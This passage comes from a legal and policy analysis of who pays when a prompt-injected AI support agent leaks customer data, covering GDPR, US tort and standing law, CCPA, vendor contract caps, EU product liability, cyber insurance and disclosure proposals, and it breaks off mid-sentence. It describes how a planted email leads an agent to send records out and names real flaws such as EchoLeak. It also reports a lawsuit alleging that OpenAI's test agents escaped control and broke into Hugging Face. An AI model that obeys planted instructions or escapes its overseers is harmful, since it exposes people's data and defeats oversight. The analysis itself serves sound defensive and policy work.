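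The merchant might also argue that the vendor acted outside its instructions, because the merchant told it to use customer records to answer customers and its software sent them to a thief. The vendor would reply that its software did what the merchant had configured it to do, with access the merchant had granted. No court appears to have decided who is right when a planted email caused the departure from instructions.

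If both companies are at fault, Article 82 lets a customer claim the full amount from either one, and the company that pays can recover the other's share. Customers therefore don't have to work out who did what. Authorities also pursue processors. In 2022 the French authority fined Dedalus Biologie, which supplied software to medical laboratories, €1.5 million after the medical details of almost 500,000 people leaked.

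The vendor usually engages the model provider as another processor and is liable to the merchant for the provider's failures. But if the vendor only sells software that the merchant runs on its own computers, and never handles the data, it isn't a processor and customers have no GDPR claim against it. If the merchant and the vendor can both prove that their security was appropriate, customers receive no compensation, even for real losses.

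### Suing the merchant in the United States

The 4,000 American customers have no federal equivalent of Article 82. They would usually sue for negligence and have to show that the merchant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and harmed them as a result. Many states also apply the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from recovering financial losses through negligence unless they also suffered an injury or property damage, and data leaks rarely cause either.

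States apply the economic loss rule differently. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals had used stolen data about a hospital group's employees to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the employer had a duty to protect data it collected and stored on computers connected to the internet, and that the rule did not block the claim. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), a federal appeals court applying Illinois and Missouri law rejected banks' claims against a supermarket chain for the cost of replacing hacked payment cards. The banks already had contracts governing card fraud, so consumers may fare better, but a customer in Illinois still has a weaker claim than one in Pennsylvania.

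Customers who sue in federal court must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury. The main precedent is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims only from the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses. The others had a false alert in their files, but the risk that someone might see it later did not give them standing to seek damages.

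The merchant's customers look more like the 1,853, because the agent sent their records to an outsider, but that does not settle whether they have standing. The Supreme Court compared the harm with wrongs that American courts have long recognised, such as defamation. The nearest traditional wrong for a leak is public disclosure of private facts, and disclosure to a single thief is not public. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), a federal appeals court accepted standing for people whose driver's licence numbers had appeared on the dark web but not for people whose numbers had only been in the stolen data. On that approach, the merchant's customers might lack standing until the attacker sells or posts their licence numbers.

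Some courts, including California's state courts, do not apply the federal rule on standing, so a company that gets a case dismissed from federal court for lack of injury may face the same plaintiffs in state court.

Most large breach cases settle long before trial. T-Mobile agreed in 2022 to pay $350 million over a breach affecting about 76 million people, which is less than $5 per person before legal fees. People who file claims get more because most of those affected never file.

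### California's fixed damages

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) avoids the problem of proving loss by letting a consumer recover a sum within a set range for each incident, or her actual losses if they are greater. FindLaw's text of the statute still shows the original range of $100 to $750, but the state adjusts the amounts for inflation. *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025) gives the current range as $107 to $799. The next adjustment is due in January 2027.

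For the merchant's 1,500 Californian customers, the range comes to:

- 1,500 × $107 = $160,500 at the minimum
- 1,500 × $799 = $1,198,500 at the maximum

A judge sets the amount based on factors such as the seriousness and duration of the misconduct, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's assets. The customers must meet several conditions to receive any of it.

**The merchant must be a "business" under the CCPA.** The usual test is annual revenue above $26,625,000. A company also qualifies if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing it. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that the company need not be in California. If the merchant has no customers beyond the 12,000 people in the leak, they would have to spend an average of about $2,200 each per year on wine for the merchant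 to pass the revenue test. Many companies that deploy support agents will be too small for this law to cover.

**The claim covers only listed kinds of data that were neither encrypted nor redacted.** Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) lists these kinds, which include a name together with a driver's licence number, medical information, or a bank card number with its security code. A name with an order history does not qualify. This claim and the duty to notify these customers exist only because the merchant kept their licence numbers.

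**Someone must have taken or disclosed the data without authority.** The statute refers to "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure". Nobody authorised the disclosure to the attacker, so the merchant is unlikely to succeed in arguing that there was no unauthorised access because its own agent looked up the records. In *Shah v. Capital One* (2025), a federal judge in California let a claim under this provision proceed even though no hacker was involved. The plaintiffs alleged that the bank's own website had passed their data to advertisers.

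**The leak must result from a failure to keep reasonable security.** The customers must prove this failure, whereas under GDPR the merchant would have to prove that its security was good enough. The customers would need the agent's configuration and logs, which they can demand once the lawsuit is under way.

The customers must give the business 30 days' written notice before claiming the fixed sums, and they can't claim them if the business cures the violation within that time. But under the statute, improving security after a breach does not cure that breach, and a merchant probably could not recover records from a thief.

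A merchant below the revenue threshold can still be liable. A separate California statute requires any business that holds this kind of information to protect it with reasonable security, and lets customers sue for losses they can prove.

### Government enforcement in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats poor data security as an unfair business practice, or as a deceptive one if the company had promised better. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of that kind, but it can order the company to run a security programme for up to twenty years and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

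State attorneys general can usually seek money. Daily Journal's *California data breach law tightens with 30-day deadline* describes a 2022 settlement in which 46 of them obtained $1.25 million from a cruise line that had waited ten months to notify customers. California's privacy regulator can also fine businesses under the CCPA, up to $2,663 per violation or $7,988 if intentional. If it counted each Californian in the merchant's database as one violation, fines at the lower rate could in theory reach nearly $4 million.

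State attorneys general have also pursued a vendor, Blackbaud, which sells donor-management software to charities, schools and hospitals. A 2020 breach exposed data that thousands of those organisations had entrusted to it, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $49.5 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia. The attorneys general did not need a contract with Blackbaud or proof of what each donor had lost, whereas a private plaintiff would normally have had to prove at least their own loss.

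### What the merchant can recover from the vendor

Once the merchant has paid for lawyers, notices and claims, it can recover little from the vendor under standard terms for business software. Salesforce's main agreement, in the version in force in 2025, capped each side's total liability at what the customer had paid for the service "in the twelve months preceding the first incident". It also excluded lost profits and indirect losses, and a separate data protection addendum placed claims about personal data under the same cap. If the merchant pays $40,000 a year for its agent, such a cap limits its recovery to $40,000, even if the leak costs it $1 million.

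Microsoft's standard customer agreement left liability for breaking confidentiality uncapped but made an exception for customer data, which stayed under the cap. A deployer that read only the heading could think it had full protection against leaks when it had almost none. OpenAI and Anthropic also limited their liability to business customers to roughly a year's fees, and supplied their services "as is" apart from specific promises.

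Vendors advertise promises to defend customers against some lawsuits. These indemnities mostly cover copyright and other intellectual property claims, such as an author's allegation that a model's output copies her book. They do not normally cover a customer whose records an agent has emailed to a criminal. Customers often have to indemnify the vendor for claims that arise from their data or from misuse of the service.

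Large deployers commonly negotiate a higher liability cap for data breaches, often several times the annual fee. A wine merchant that accepts the terms on a web page can't negotiate, and may have to rely on insurance for losses above the cap.

Courts sometimes set a cap aside. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and Delta Air Lines put its losses at over $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with a claim of gross negligence, which caps often do not cover. But gross negligence means much more than a mistake, so it would be hard to show against a vendor that had installed ordinary filters against planted instructions. German courts are stricter about caps and may refuse to enforce standard ones even between businesses.

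These clauses do not bind the merchant's customers, who never agreed to them. Under GDPR, customers can claim full compensation from a vendor that is at fault, regardless of its contract with the merchant.

### Suing the vendor directly in the United States

American customers have no contract with the vendor, so they would have to sue it for negligence or under product liability law. Product liability appeals to plaintiffs because in many states they can win by proving that a product was defective, without proving that the maker was careless. But it applies only to products, which courts have traditionally taken to mean physical goods. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, defines a product as tangible property but allows courts to include other things that people distribute and use similarly.

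Judges have begun to use that flexibility for software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that claims about the app's design could proceed. The case settled before an appeals court could review the ruling. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. Two of the ten claims in the complaint are for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

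Proving that the agent is a product would not necessarily help the wine merchant's customers. The lawsuits against chatbot companies mostly allege deaths, injuries and illness. Product liability law compensates people for such harm and for damaged property, and the economic loss rule is strongest in this area of law. A customer who spent ten hours replacing her driver's licence has lost time and money, but a product liability court would not normally recognise that as an injury. For most data leaks, the type of harm is a bigger obstacle than the definition of a product.

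### California's AB 316

Under AB 316, a California statute in force since 1 January 2026, if a plaintiff alleges that artificial intelligence caused her harm, a defendant that developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the wine merchant's case, this rule applies to the model provider, the vendor and the merchant.

The statute removes one defense but creates no new liability. Customers still have to prove negligence or some other claim, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. The vendor can say that the merchant gave the agent too much access, the merchant can say that the vendor shipped it that way, and both can blame the attacker. When an attacker manipulates an agent into leaking data, the parties would make these arguments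 even without the statute, so it probably matters more when an agent does damage with no outsider involved.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. Foreseeability matters legally because AB 316 still lets defendants dispute it.

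The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint contrasts this with 27 incidents the company had disclosed publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

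The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither requires the state to show that software is a product. Courts have split on public nuisance claims against companies. California courts upheld one against paint makers over lead in older houses, and the companies eventually settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one in a 2021 case about opioid painkillers.

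California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations. The penalties would go to public funds. Hugging Face and anyone whose data the agents reached would have to bring their own claims for their losses.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, and as of early December 2026 there is no reported ruling on any of the allegations.

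### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, while American judges are still deciding that question. The directive replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification through an update counts as a new release. A vendor that replaces the language model inside an existing agent might therefore bring the agent under the new directive, if the change is large enough.

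Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things:

- how people can be expected to use the product
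- its ability to keep learning after release
- the effect of other products connected to it
- any cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety

This test is hard to apply to prompt injection. No vendor can yet rule it out, so a vendor could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect defence. A claimant could answer that people are entitled to expect some check between the outside messages an agent reads, the private records it can access and the email it sends.

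The rules on evidence favour claimants. If a claimant presents facts that make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

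A manufacturer is just as liable when a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. It can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was an update, or a missing security update, within its control. Contract terms can't exclude its liability to the injured person. A model provider whose model makes the agent defective can also be liable, as the maker of a component.

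Despite these advantages, the directive gives the wine merchant's customers no claim for feeling anxious or losing money to a scam. It compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. When the agent emails the customer database to a stranger, the merchant still has its copy, so no data has been destroyed or corrupted. Recital 24, in the directive's explanatory introduction, states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination "should not by themselves trigger liability under this Directive".

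A leak could still lead to a claim in unusual cases, such as when a patient develops a diagnosed psychiatric illness after an agent exposes her medical history. A family could also claim for lost photographs if a planted message caused an agent to delete them as well as copy them. The merchant could never claim, because the directive compensates only natural persons.

The recital preserves claims under other laws, so the customers keep their rights under GDPR. The Product Liability Directive applies to every vendor and makes proof easier, but it does not cover ordinary leaks. Those leaks fall under GDPR, which can hold a vendor liable only if the vendor handles the data and has broken one of its duties.

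### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have filled part of this gap. It would have applied to claims under national law that somebody's fault in connection with an AI system had caused harm, which could have included harm to privacy. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and created a rebuttable presumption that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

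The wine merchant's customers probably lost little from the directive's absence. A support agent for a wine shop is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so the directive's rule on disclosing evidence would not have applied to it. For systems that aren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. Without the directive, a European whose data leaked through software that the vendor sold but never operated must rely on her own country's negligence law, and she usually has to prove what went wrong inside a system she has never seen.

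## The case for keeping the present rules

Under current law the wine merchant has to report the leak, faces most of the claims and can recover little from its vendor. Defenders of these rules think the law is right to hold the merchant responsible first. They argue that an organisation that uses an agent to handle other people's data should answer for it as it does for its staff and older software, without special rules for AI.

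### The same duty whatever the tool

The GDPR's introductory recitals state that protection should be "technologically neutral" and should not depend on the techniques a company uses, because otherwise companies could circumvent it. If the rules varied with the tool, a merchant could reduce its duties to customers by replacing its support clerks with software.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argued in 2024 that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion that year in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had given a grieving customer wrong advice about bereavement fares, and Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that and ordered the airline to pay about C$800 under the ordinary law on careless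 statements, without needing an AI statute.

Business groups also support technology-neutral law. In 2023 the US Chamber of Commerce's commission on AI recommended it and advised legislators to check what existing law covers before adding to it. *POPIA still holds you accountable if AI causes a breach* (Duby, 2026) applies the principle to South Africa, where an organisation must secure the personal information it holds, "whoever or whatever touches it". Duby works for Cloudera, a data software company, and such companies have an interest in a rule that leaves this duty with their customers.

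Technological neutrality is a good reason not to let a merchant owe less because it uses an agent. It is a weaker reason to leave the rules on vendors unchanged, since a rule that made every software vendor liable for insecure products would be just as neutral. The EU's new product liability directive covers software of all kinds.

### What the deployer chose

The February 2026 guidance on AI agents from the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, determines deployers' responsibility by asking who would be responsible if another organisation provided the same service without AI. A travel agency that books a company's trips handles staff data as the company's processor. Likewise, a vendor that supplies a complete agent and handles customer data is a processor, and the company remains the controller.

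When an agent looks up a record, the AEPD traces the access to the system's design, its configuration or a user's request. The controller contributed to the design, at least by choosing to use an agent.

The guidance requires controllers to be diligent "in all cases" about what outside services do with the data, such as reusing it to retrain a model. A controller that runs its own agent can decide which services the agent reaches. A controller that buys the agent as a complete service must also examine the contract, how long the vendor keeps data and the vendor's suppliers. If the impact on people warrants it, the AEPD expects evidence beyond the paperwork, such as tests and a review of incidents that other controllers have reported.

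It also recommends the "Rule of 2", which engineers adapted from browser security, as a minimum safeguard. Under this rule, an agent without human supervision should not read untrusted material, reach sensitive data and act on the outside world all at once. The merchant could comply by having the agent draft replies for a clerk to send.

Defenders of the present rules rely heavily on choices like these. The merchant let its agent search 12,000 records to answer questions about single orders, and it kept licence numbers it no longer needed. The vendor may not have known the numbers were there. But the AEPD was applying existing law, not arguing that vendors should owe no more, and the argument from choice works only when the deployer had a choice. The researchers who found EchoLeak say no administrator setting would have helped.

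### One party to answer, with contracts behind it

Under the present rules, a customer can complain to the merchant without first working out whose software failed, and the companies can argue afterwards about how to split the liability. If she had to identify the company at fault first, many claims would go no further.

This is a strong argument against releasing deployers from liability, but it gives little reason to oppose adding the vendor as a second defendant. GDPR already lets a customer claim the full amount from either company when both are at fault.

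Contracts are supposed to settle what the present rules leave open. The deployer and the vendor know the price and the planned use, so they can agree on who bears which loss, and a vendor that accepts more risk can charge more. Large deployers do negotiate this way, but small ones mostly accept the vendor's standard liability cap.

### Objections to making vendors liable

No vendor can yet stop prompt injection. The security newsletter secureagentics reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI labs regard the technology as fundamentally, and possibly permanently, vulnerable to it. A vendor that had to pay for every successful attack would in effect insure all its customers against a crime it cannot prevent, even though the customers decide which records to connect. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers treat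 55 AI threats, concludes that the first remedy for this weakness is to change the agent's configuration. The only certain defence, according to the paper, is to remove one of the three abilities that make a leak possible, which the deployer can often do.

The objection is much stronger against automatic liability for every leak than against liability for careless design. Microsoft could not make its model immune to planted instructions, but it closed the route through which Copilot's answers contacted outside addresses.

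Small developers and volunteers also worry about liability. In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the Python programming language, warned that the draft Cyber Resilience Act could make it financially liable for other companies' products that contained its code, though it earned nothing from them. EU legislators responded by exempting open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and they put a similar exemption in the new product liability directive. These exemptions largely protect volunteers but don't cover a five-person start-up selling a commercial agent. One large claim that Microsoft could easily pay could bankrupt such a company.

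Defenders also point out that courts have no settled standard of care for software developers. American judges have been reluctant to create one at least since *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), in which a federal court refused to recognise a new tort of "computer malpractice". Without a standard, a vendor can't know in advance how much filtering it needs to avoid liability.

The difficulty affects deployers as well, because European courts already have to decide whether a controller's security was appropriate. Defenders can reply that judging the merchant is easier. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. A clerk or an agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about one name. A judge can see without a technical standard that downloading the list exposes more people than the task requires. Judging how well a vendor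 trained its filters is harder, though judges could ask equally simple questions about a product's defaults.

### How cyber insurance treats agent leaks

If deployers bear the losses, they need insurance to spread them. Cyber insurance pays for things such as forensic investigation, legal costs and lost business after a security incident. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) puts the global market at nearly $15 billion last year.

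Most of these policies are written for a security event, such as unauthorised access to a computer system. An agent sending out records with access its owner gave it may not count as one. Leung and colleagues treat it as unsettled whether prompt injection is unauthorised access. The merchant would argue that a criminal took control of its software. The insurer could answer that the criminal only sent an email to an address that invites email from anyone.

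The merchant is in a better position than a company whose agent misbehaves on its own, because the merchant's case involves an attacker. Karthik Ramakrishnan, head of the specialist insurer Armilla, told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that cases with no conventional attacker are harder. Many cyber policies also have a separate privacy liability section, which may cover a wrongful disclosure of personal data however it happened. A merchant buying cover should check whether the policy has this section and whether the section requires a break-in.

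### Which insurers have excluded AI

Insurers have moved in both directions, and the type of policy matters a great deal.

| Insurer or drafting body | What it did | Type of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard American forms | Offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026 | General liability |
| W. R. Berkley | Filed an exclusion for almost any use of AI in late 2025 | Directors', professional and fiduciary liability |
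| AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual, Philadelphia | Filed their own AI exclusions in 2025 and 2026 | Varies; not all the forms are public |
| Coalition | Added cover for AI-related security failures in March 2024 | Cyber |
| Beazley | Added cover for some losses from a company's own use of AI in September 2026 | Cyber |

A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show that the insurer has used it. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said that insurers were increasingly filing to use the Verisk forms, and that nobody would know how widely they applied them until policies came up for renewal.

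The Verisk exclusions probably cost the wine merchant little. They remove cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes some invasions of privacy, but many general liability policies have already excluded data leaks since about 2014. The Berkley exclusion could hurt the merchant indirectly, because a small vendor with that exclusion in its professional liability policy may have no money to pay a claim it loses.

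Cyber insurance wording is mostly becoming clearer. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said, in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, that underwriters recognise the importance of a product that responds to these events. The clearer wording can still leave gaps. *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* (Rosanes, 2026) found that one September change by Beazley dealt with attackers who use AI but left questions open about a client's own AI. About a week later, *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported new provisions for allegations that a company's use of AI had broken regulations, and for income lost when it has to shut an AI system down. The merchant would want the regulatory cover if a data protection authority investigated its agent.

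Most insurers have taken no position. Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026) reports that researchers at the think tank RAND concluded that this silence keeps a payout possible but makes a dispute more likely. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Brokers earn money by placing cover, so Doyle would be expected to dislike exclusions.

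### What prices could teach deployers

Insurers could also do some of the regulating. If an insurer charged less to cover an agent that can't email strangers, the merchant would learn from the quote which setting matters, without having to understand prompt injection. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers base premiums on an agent's safeguards and security test scores, and take independent audits into account. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity and which later set safety standards for electrical goods. Similar standards for AI agents might eventually give courts the measure of reasonable care that they lack.

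Little of this happens yet. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers or brokers, describe agent risk as "largely unpriced". Leung and colleagues found no product that appears to price the dangerous combination of abilities directly. There are also few losses to learn from. RAND examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits. Misinformation and deepfakes accounted for 84% of the incidents, and 60% of the lawsuits concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Sellers (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that merely use AI barely appear in those figures.

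Past losses may be a poor guide to future ones because agents change faster than claims data accumulate, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely on tests of the agent itself.

Trout and colleagues' advice on insurance contracts creates a more serious problem for defenders of the present rules. They advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at model providers, because so many deployers depend on the same few models that one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. If insurers followed that advice, the merchant would be insured for its own mistakes but not for a leak that began with a flaw in the model, which it could neither see nor fix.

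### The small deployer

The main difficulty with the present rules is that they require a wine shop to supervise a technology company. The merchant can't negotiate the vendor's terms or inspect the model, and has no staff who could run the tests the AEPD has in mind. According to the newsletter secureagentics, a January 2026 report by Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, said that putting responsibility for governance on end users "is unlikely to be workable in all cases". The newsletter adds that the report suggested suppliers might eventually have to build in stronger controls before release.

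Defenders can reasonably reply that the merchant doesn't need to inspect the model to limit what the agent can access, and that it could have deleted the licence numbers with no technical knowledge. Under GDPR, cost is also a factor in whether security was appropriate, so a small shop doesn't have to match a bank's security.

The merchant does not have to do all the checking itself. Under GDPR, controllers may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and those processors must supply the information that proves compliance and permit audits. A vendor with thousands of customers can commission one audit and show it to all of them. Insurers can also check on behalf of many small clients, and HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Small businesses may be slow to buy it. In Snape's *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*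 (2026), the head of the insurance distributor CRC Specialty expects a hard conversation with clients about budgets, even though they recognise the risk.

The reply is convincing for the wine merchant's leak if the vendor's product lets customers restrict look-ups and outgoing mail. It doesn't work for a flaw like EchoLeak, because a deployer could have avoided that flaw only by knowing about it, and the present rules rarely require vendors to disclose such flaws before criminals exploit them.

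## The case for wider disclosure duties

On 9 November 2026 the office of Washington State's attorney general, Nick Brown, proposed that legislators require organisations that use AI to inform residents "if an AI agent gains access to their personal information without ...", according to Law360's *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*. Other proposals would make vendors disclose flaws in their agents before anyone has proved a leak, or make companies report near misses to a central body. Each would reveal failures that companies can now keep to themselves.

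### Washington's proposal

The rule would probably close a gap in the state's definition of a breach. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.255.005* defines a breach as an "unauthorized acquisition" of data, while the proposal refers to access. Suppose the wine merchant finds that its agent looked up the 600 Washington customers on a stranger's instruction, but has no record of what the agent then sent. Today the merchant could conclude that it has no evidence of an acquisition and tell nobody, but under the proposal it would probably have to notify all 600. A rule that names AI agents would also stop companies from arguing that their software falls under the exception for an "employee or agent".

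However, a court might find that the agent's access was authorised, whoever prompted it, because the merchant gave it permission to read every record. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken the federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database. Washington judges wouldn't have to read a breach law the same way, but a bill should state that an agent has no authority when it acts on an outsider's instruction. It should also specify whether the duty covers break-ins by somebody else's agent.

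The proposal is part of the office's annual report on data breaches. Organisations reported 197 breaches to the state and sent residents more than 3.5 million notices, according to the office's news release, *AG's annual Data Breach Report recommends stronger protections for Washingtonians' personal information*. KIRO 7's *Data breaches hit Washington 197 times in latest attorney general report* (2026) reports that 139 were cyberattacks, 86 of them ransomware, and that 148 exposed Social Security numbers. These totals don't show how many breaches involved an AI agent.

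No bill appears to exist as of early December 2026, and the legislature's next regular session begins in January. Legislators have acted on requests from the Washington State Attorney General's Office before, and the office credits those requests for the 2015 breach law, which legislators updated in 2019. But they can be slow. Cascade PBS (2024) reported that the office asked them in its 2024 edition to treat taxpayer identification numbers as personal information, and the office repeats the request in this year's edition. According to GeekWire, a general privacy law has failed for seven years because of a dispute over whether consumers should be able to sue.

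### Making vendors disclose flaws

Salesforce knew about the Agentforce flaw for months before Zenity's demonstration became public. Until then, the businesses using those agents had no reason to search their records for planted instructions. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a warning only once attackers are exploiting a flaw. Under a wider duty, a vendor would have to tell its customers about any flaw that could have exposed their data, even if it knew of no victim.

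The best argument for this duty is that it would make the existing duties effective. A deployer has to report a breach only after discovering it, and when a leak comes through a vendor's flaw, the vendor may hold most of the evidence. If the vendor described the malicious message and gave the dates when the flaw was open, each deployer could search its own mail to find out whether it had a breach to report. Otherwise the public has to rely on the vendor's assurance that nobody exploited the flaw.

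No legislature appears to have taken up a duty in quite this form. The closest written proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft reporting system from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a "credible" data exposure, a lower bar than a proved leak. It is unclear whether a flaw with no known victims, like EchoLeak, would count as credible.

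SAFE would bind only companies that join, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Still, some vendors already do part of what a legal duty would require. Since 2024, Microsoft has published identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install, and it did so for EchoLeak.

Vendors also can't disclose flaws they don't know about. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* introduces FLARE-AI, an open-source system that helps independent researchers report problems, including privacy leaks, to the people who can fix them.

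### Reporting near misses, as pilots do

If a limit on outgoing mail had stopped the merchant's agent from sending the 12,000 records, other deployers could have learned almost as much from the incident, without any harm to the customers. Few breach laws would require anyone to report such a near miss. In aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports of near misses since 1976. NASA runs it for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

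In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using NASA's aviation safety reporting system. Another transmission drowned out part of an air traffic controller's message, so Accascina mistook an instruction to stay out of restricted airspace for a clearance and flew in. The mistake caused no harm, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day. Accascina reported the mistake because NASA can't punish anyone and because prompt filing gave limited immunity for an unintended violation.

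SAFE is partly based on this model. Members would report certain near misses as well as break-ins and leaks, and send an initial confidential report within four business days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would also preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls and the permissions it held. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can see everything the agent does.

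SAFE lacks two important parts of the aviation system. Companies would run it themselves, with governments as "non-controlling observers", so it has no equivalent of NASA. It also offers no legal protection to a company that reports its own failure. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback, but agreeing with a draft is much less risky for a company than handing over a record that customers' lawyers could later demand.

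Others want a public system, and the Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to create one. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses an argument by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis that the EU should separate the reporting of AI incidents from liability and set up independent investigators. Congress has already partly separated reporting from liability for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Under a 2022 law, plaintiffs can't use a company's report to the government as evidence against it, though they can still sue over the attack.

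Immunity would be harder to secure for AI companies. Commenting on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that legislators would offer it after the summer's disclosures about escaped agents. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray without anyone reporting it, whereas an AI oversight body would know only what companies chose to tell it. That makes honest reporting more valuable and harder to verify.

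### Laws on AI incidents

The definition of an AI incident used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reproduced in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), includes infringements of privacy, so it would cover the merchant's leak. The main laws that require AI incident reports set a much higher threshold.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, often the vendor, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is one of those rights, so a leak of personal data could qualify.

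The larger obstacle is that the system must be high-risk, which covers uses such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The vendor of a recruitment agent that leaked applicants' files might have to report the leak, but the vendor of the wine merchant's support agent almost certainly would not. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

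California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies only to developers of the most powerful models. In the merchant's case only the model provider could owe a report. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers:

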